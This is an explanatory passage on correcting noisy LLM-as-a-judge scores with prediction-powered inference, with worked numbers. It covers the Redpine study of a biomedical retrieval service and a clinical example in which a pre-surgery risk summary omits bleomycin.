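If the evaluator needs only an average, an imperfect judge can still be useful. Prediction-powered inference combines the judge's scores on many items with expert scores on a small random sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the basic estimate for yes-or-no labels, and the same formula works for numbered scores:

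$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{J} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(J_j - E_j).$$

$\bar{J}$ is the judge's average score on the large set. The second term is the judge's signed bias on the $m$ sampled items, where $J_j$ is the judge's score on item $j$ and $E_j$ is the expert's.

Suppose the judge averages 3.80 on 2,000 essays. On 100 other essays chosen at random from the same group, it scores 0.30 points higher than the experts on average, so the corrected average is 3.50. The uncertainty comes from both sets. If the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 1.1 and the gaps between judge and expert have one of 0.6, the standard error is

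$$\sqrt{\frac{1.1^2}{2{,}000} + \frac{0.6^2}{100}} \approx 0.065,$$

which gives a 95% interval of about ±0.13 points. If the experts' own scores have a standard deviation of 1.2, their 100 scores alone would give an interval of about ±0.24.

Subtracting the bias and then treating the 2,000 adjusted scores as expert scores would give an interval of ±0.05, which is too narrow because it ignores the uncertainty in the estimated bias.

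How much the judge helps depends on $\rho^2$, the square of its correlation with the experts. Arawjo uses a formula for the number of expert scores that would give the same precision without a judge:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1-\rho^2(1-N_{\text{lab}}/N)},$$

where $N_{\text{lab}}$ is the number of items with expert scores and $N$ is the total number of items. The table applies it to 100 expert scores.

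| $\rho^2$ | 2,000 items in total | Unlimited items |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 123 | 125 |
| 0.4 | 161 | 167 |
| 0.6 | 233 | 250 |
| 0.8 | 417 | 500 |

Even unlimited scores from a judge with a $\rho^2$ of 0.4 are worth only 67 extra expert scores. Arawjo considers a judge worthwhile at 0.4 and too poor to use below 0.2. He also recommends at least 30 expert scores for each group in a comparison.

When Arawjo applied a version of the method to the four essay topics, the false difference disappeared (p = 0.31). He repeated the analysis with 300 random samples of 30 essays per topic. A researcher using the corrected tests would have reported a difference in 3.7% of those samples, whereas the uncorrected scores produced the false finding every time.

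Correction can also reveal a real difference. In a synthetic example, scores from a judge that favored longer answers showed no benefit from a plainer writing style, which made answers shorter. With 15 human-scored items per style, the corrected estimate was a gain of 1.43 points out of 25, close to the true gain of 1.5.

*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the approach to search engines, where people rate individual documents but the evaluator wants an average over whole queries.

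The correction applies to averages, not individual scores. In the example of 1,000 essays, the judge and the experts each pass 500 students, so the correction leaves the pass rate unchanged and 120 students still get the wrong result. The method also depends on random sampling and sound expert scores.

### The Redpine study

Redpine, a Swedish company that gives AI systems access to scientific papers, combined several of these methods in a study of its own product. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026) had Claude Opus 5 answer 179 biomedical questions twice, once with web search alone and once with web search and Redpine's service. Each question had two to four claims that a good answer should state. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each answer stated, contradicted or did not address each claim.

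The judge found 80.1% of the required claims in answers with Redpine and 70.2% in answers without it. The average gain was 10.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 5.8 to 14.2. That interval reflects variation between questions but not errors by the judge.

Three experts with PhDs then labelled a sample without knowing which answers had used Redpine. All three labelled the answers to 22 randomly chosen questions, and only one expert labelled the answers to each of 18 more. Beforehand, Dorm and Vesterbacka decided to call the judge adequate only if the experts' alpha reached 0.80 on whether an answer stated a claim and 0.667 on the three-way label.

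The judge passed the alt-test against all three experts with a tolerance of 0.2. Its average kappa with an expert was 0.59, compared with 0.48 between two experts, and it matched the experts' majority on 90% of the claims that had one. Many studies would have approved the judge on these results, but Dorm and Vesterbacka drew no conclusion about whether the judge was adequate because the experts' alphas were only 0.53 and 0.49. They point out that the alt-test becomes easier to pass as experts disagree more.

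Most disagreements were about whether an answer had stated a claim or not addressed it, so clearer rules for partial statements might improve the study. Alpha was 0.75 for questions on sepsis but 0.23 for neuroimmunology and 0.20 for immunology, although the last figure comes from only 16 claims.

Prediction-powered inference gave an estimated gain of 15.5 points, with an interval from −1.9 to 33.0. This corrected estimate is higher than the judge's, but its interval includes zero. The interval is wide mainly because the judge rated the two answers equal on 88 of the questions, and the experts labelled only two of those.

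If the weights reflect the size of that group, each of the two labelled questions represents 44 others, or about a quarter of the whole set. Changing the verdict on one of three claims in one answer would then move the estimate by about 8 points. With 20 labelled questions from the group instead of two, the same change would move it by less than 1 point.

A simpler correction gives a much lower estimate. On the 22 random questions, the gain was 29.9 points by the judge's scores and 24.9 by the experts', so the judge's scores overstated it by 5 points. Subtracting 5 from the judge's overall gain of 10.0 leaves 5.0. The weighted estimate of 15.5 makes better use of the design, but the gap between the two estimates shows how little the expert labels establish about the size of the gain.

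Dorm and Vesterbacka conclude that the experts' ratings support the direction of the gain, but that its size depends on the judge's estimate. The experts' gain on the 22 questions has an interval from 11.6 to 38.2 points, which does support the direction, but those questions happened to include too many on which the judge had scored a large difference. The questions also came from papers in Redpine's own collection, which favours its service, and correcting the judge's scores cannot remove that advantage.

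### When one missed fact can cause serious harm

In safety-critical work, a single omission may matter more than the average. Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) examine this problem in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, using an imaginary clinic that assesses patients before surgery. One language model summarises the risks as an anaesthetist, others write summaries as specialists, and an LLM judge scores from 0 to 100 how well the anaesthetist's summary matches each specialist's.

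The main example is bleomycin, a cancer drug that can leave a patient's lungs sensitive to high levels of oxygen for years. Anaesthetists routinely give oxygen at these levels, which can cause fatal lung damage in such a patient. Leaving bleomycin out of the summary is far more serious than leaving out a minor risk, although each is a single omission.

The judge's score is a weighted sum. Coverage of the specialist's risks and attention to critical items count for 30% each, correctness for 20%, and the recommended actions and the order of the risks for 10% each. Suppose the anaesthetist's summary is perfect except that it omits bleomycin, a critical item and one of the specialist's ten risks. Coverage is then 0.9, and missing one critical item limits the critical-items score to 0.4. The total is at most 100 × (0.30 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.4 + 0.40) = 79, which the system labels "medium" agreement.

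To prevent this, when the summary misses a critical item, the system caps the total at 69 and sends the case to a person. The cap works only if the specialist's summary mentions the item. If both summaries omit bleomycin, they can agree perfectly and nothing triggers a review. Clegg and colleagues also warn that some criteria, such as whether a statement is "factually supported", have no exact definition, and that a model may not calculate a score in the way it describes. They argue for exact rules, calculations done in ordinary code, and evidence that people can trace. The system is an illustration, and they report no error rates for it.

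An evaluator of such a system could plant critical facts in realistic patient records and count how many the system misses. The records should vary in wording, since doctors abbreviate drugs and measurements in different ways. To show with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than 1% of these facts, the evaluator would need about 300 independent records with no misses. With even one miss, the study would need more records.
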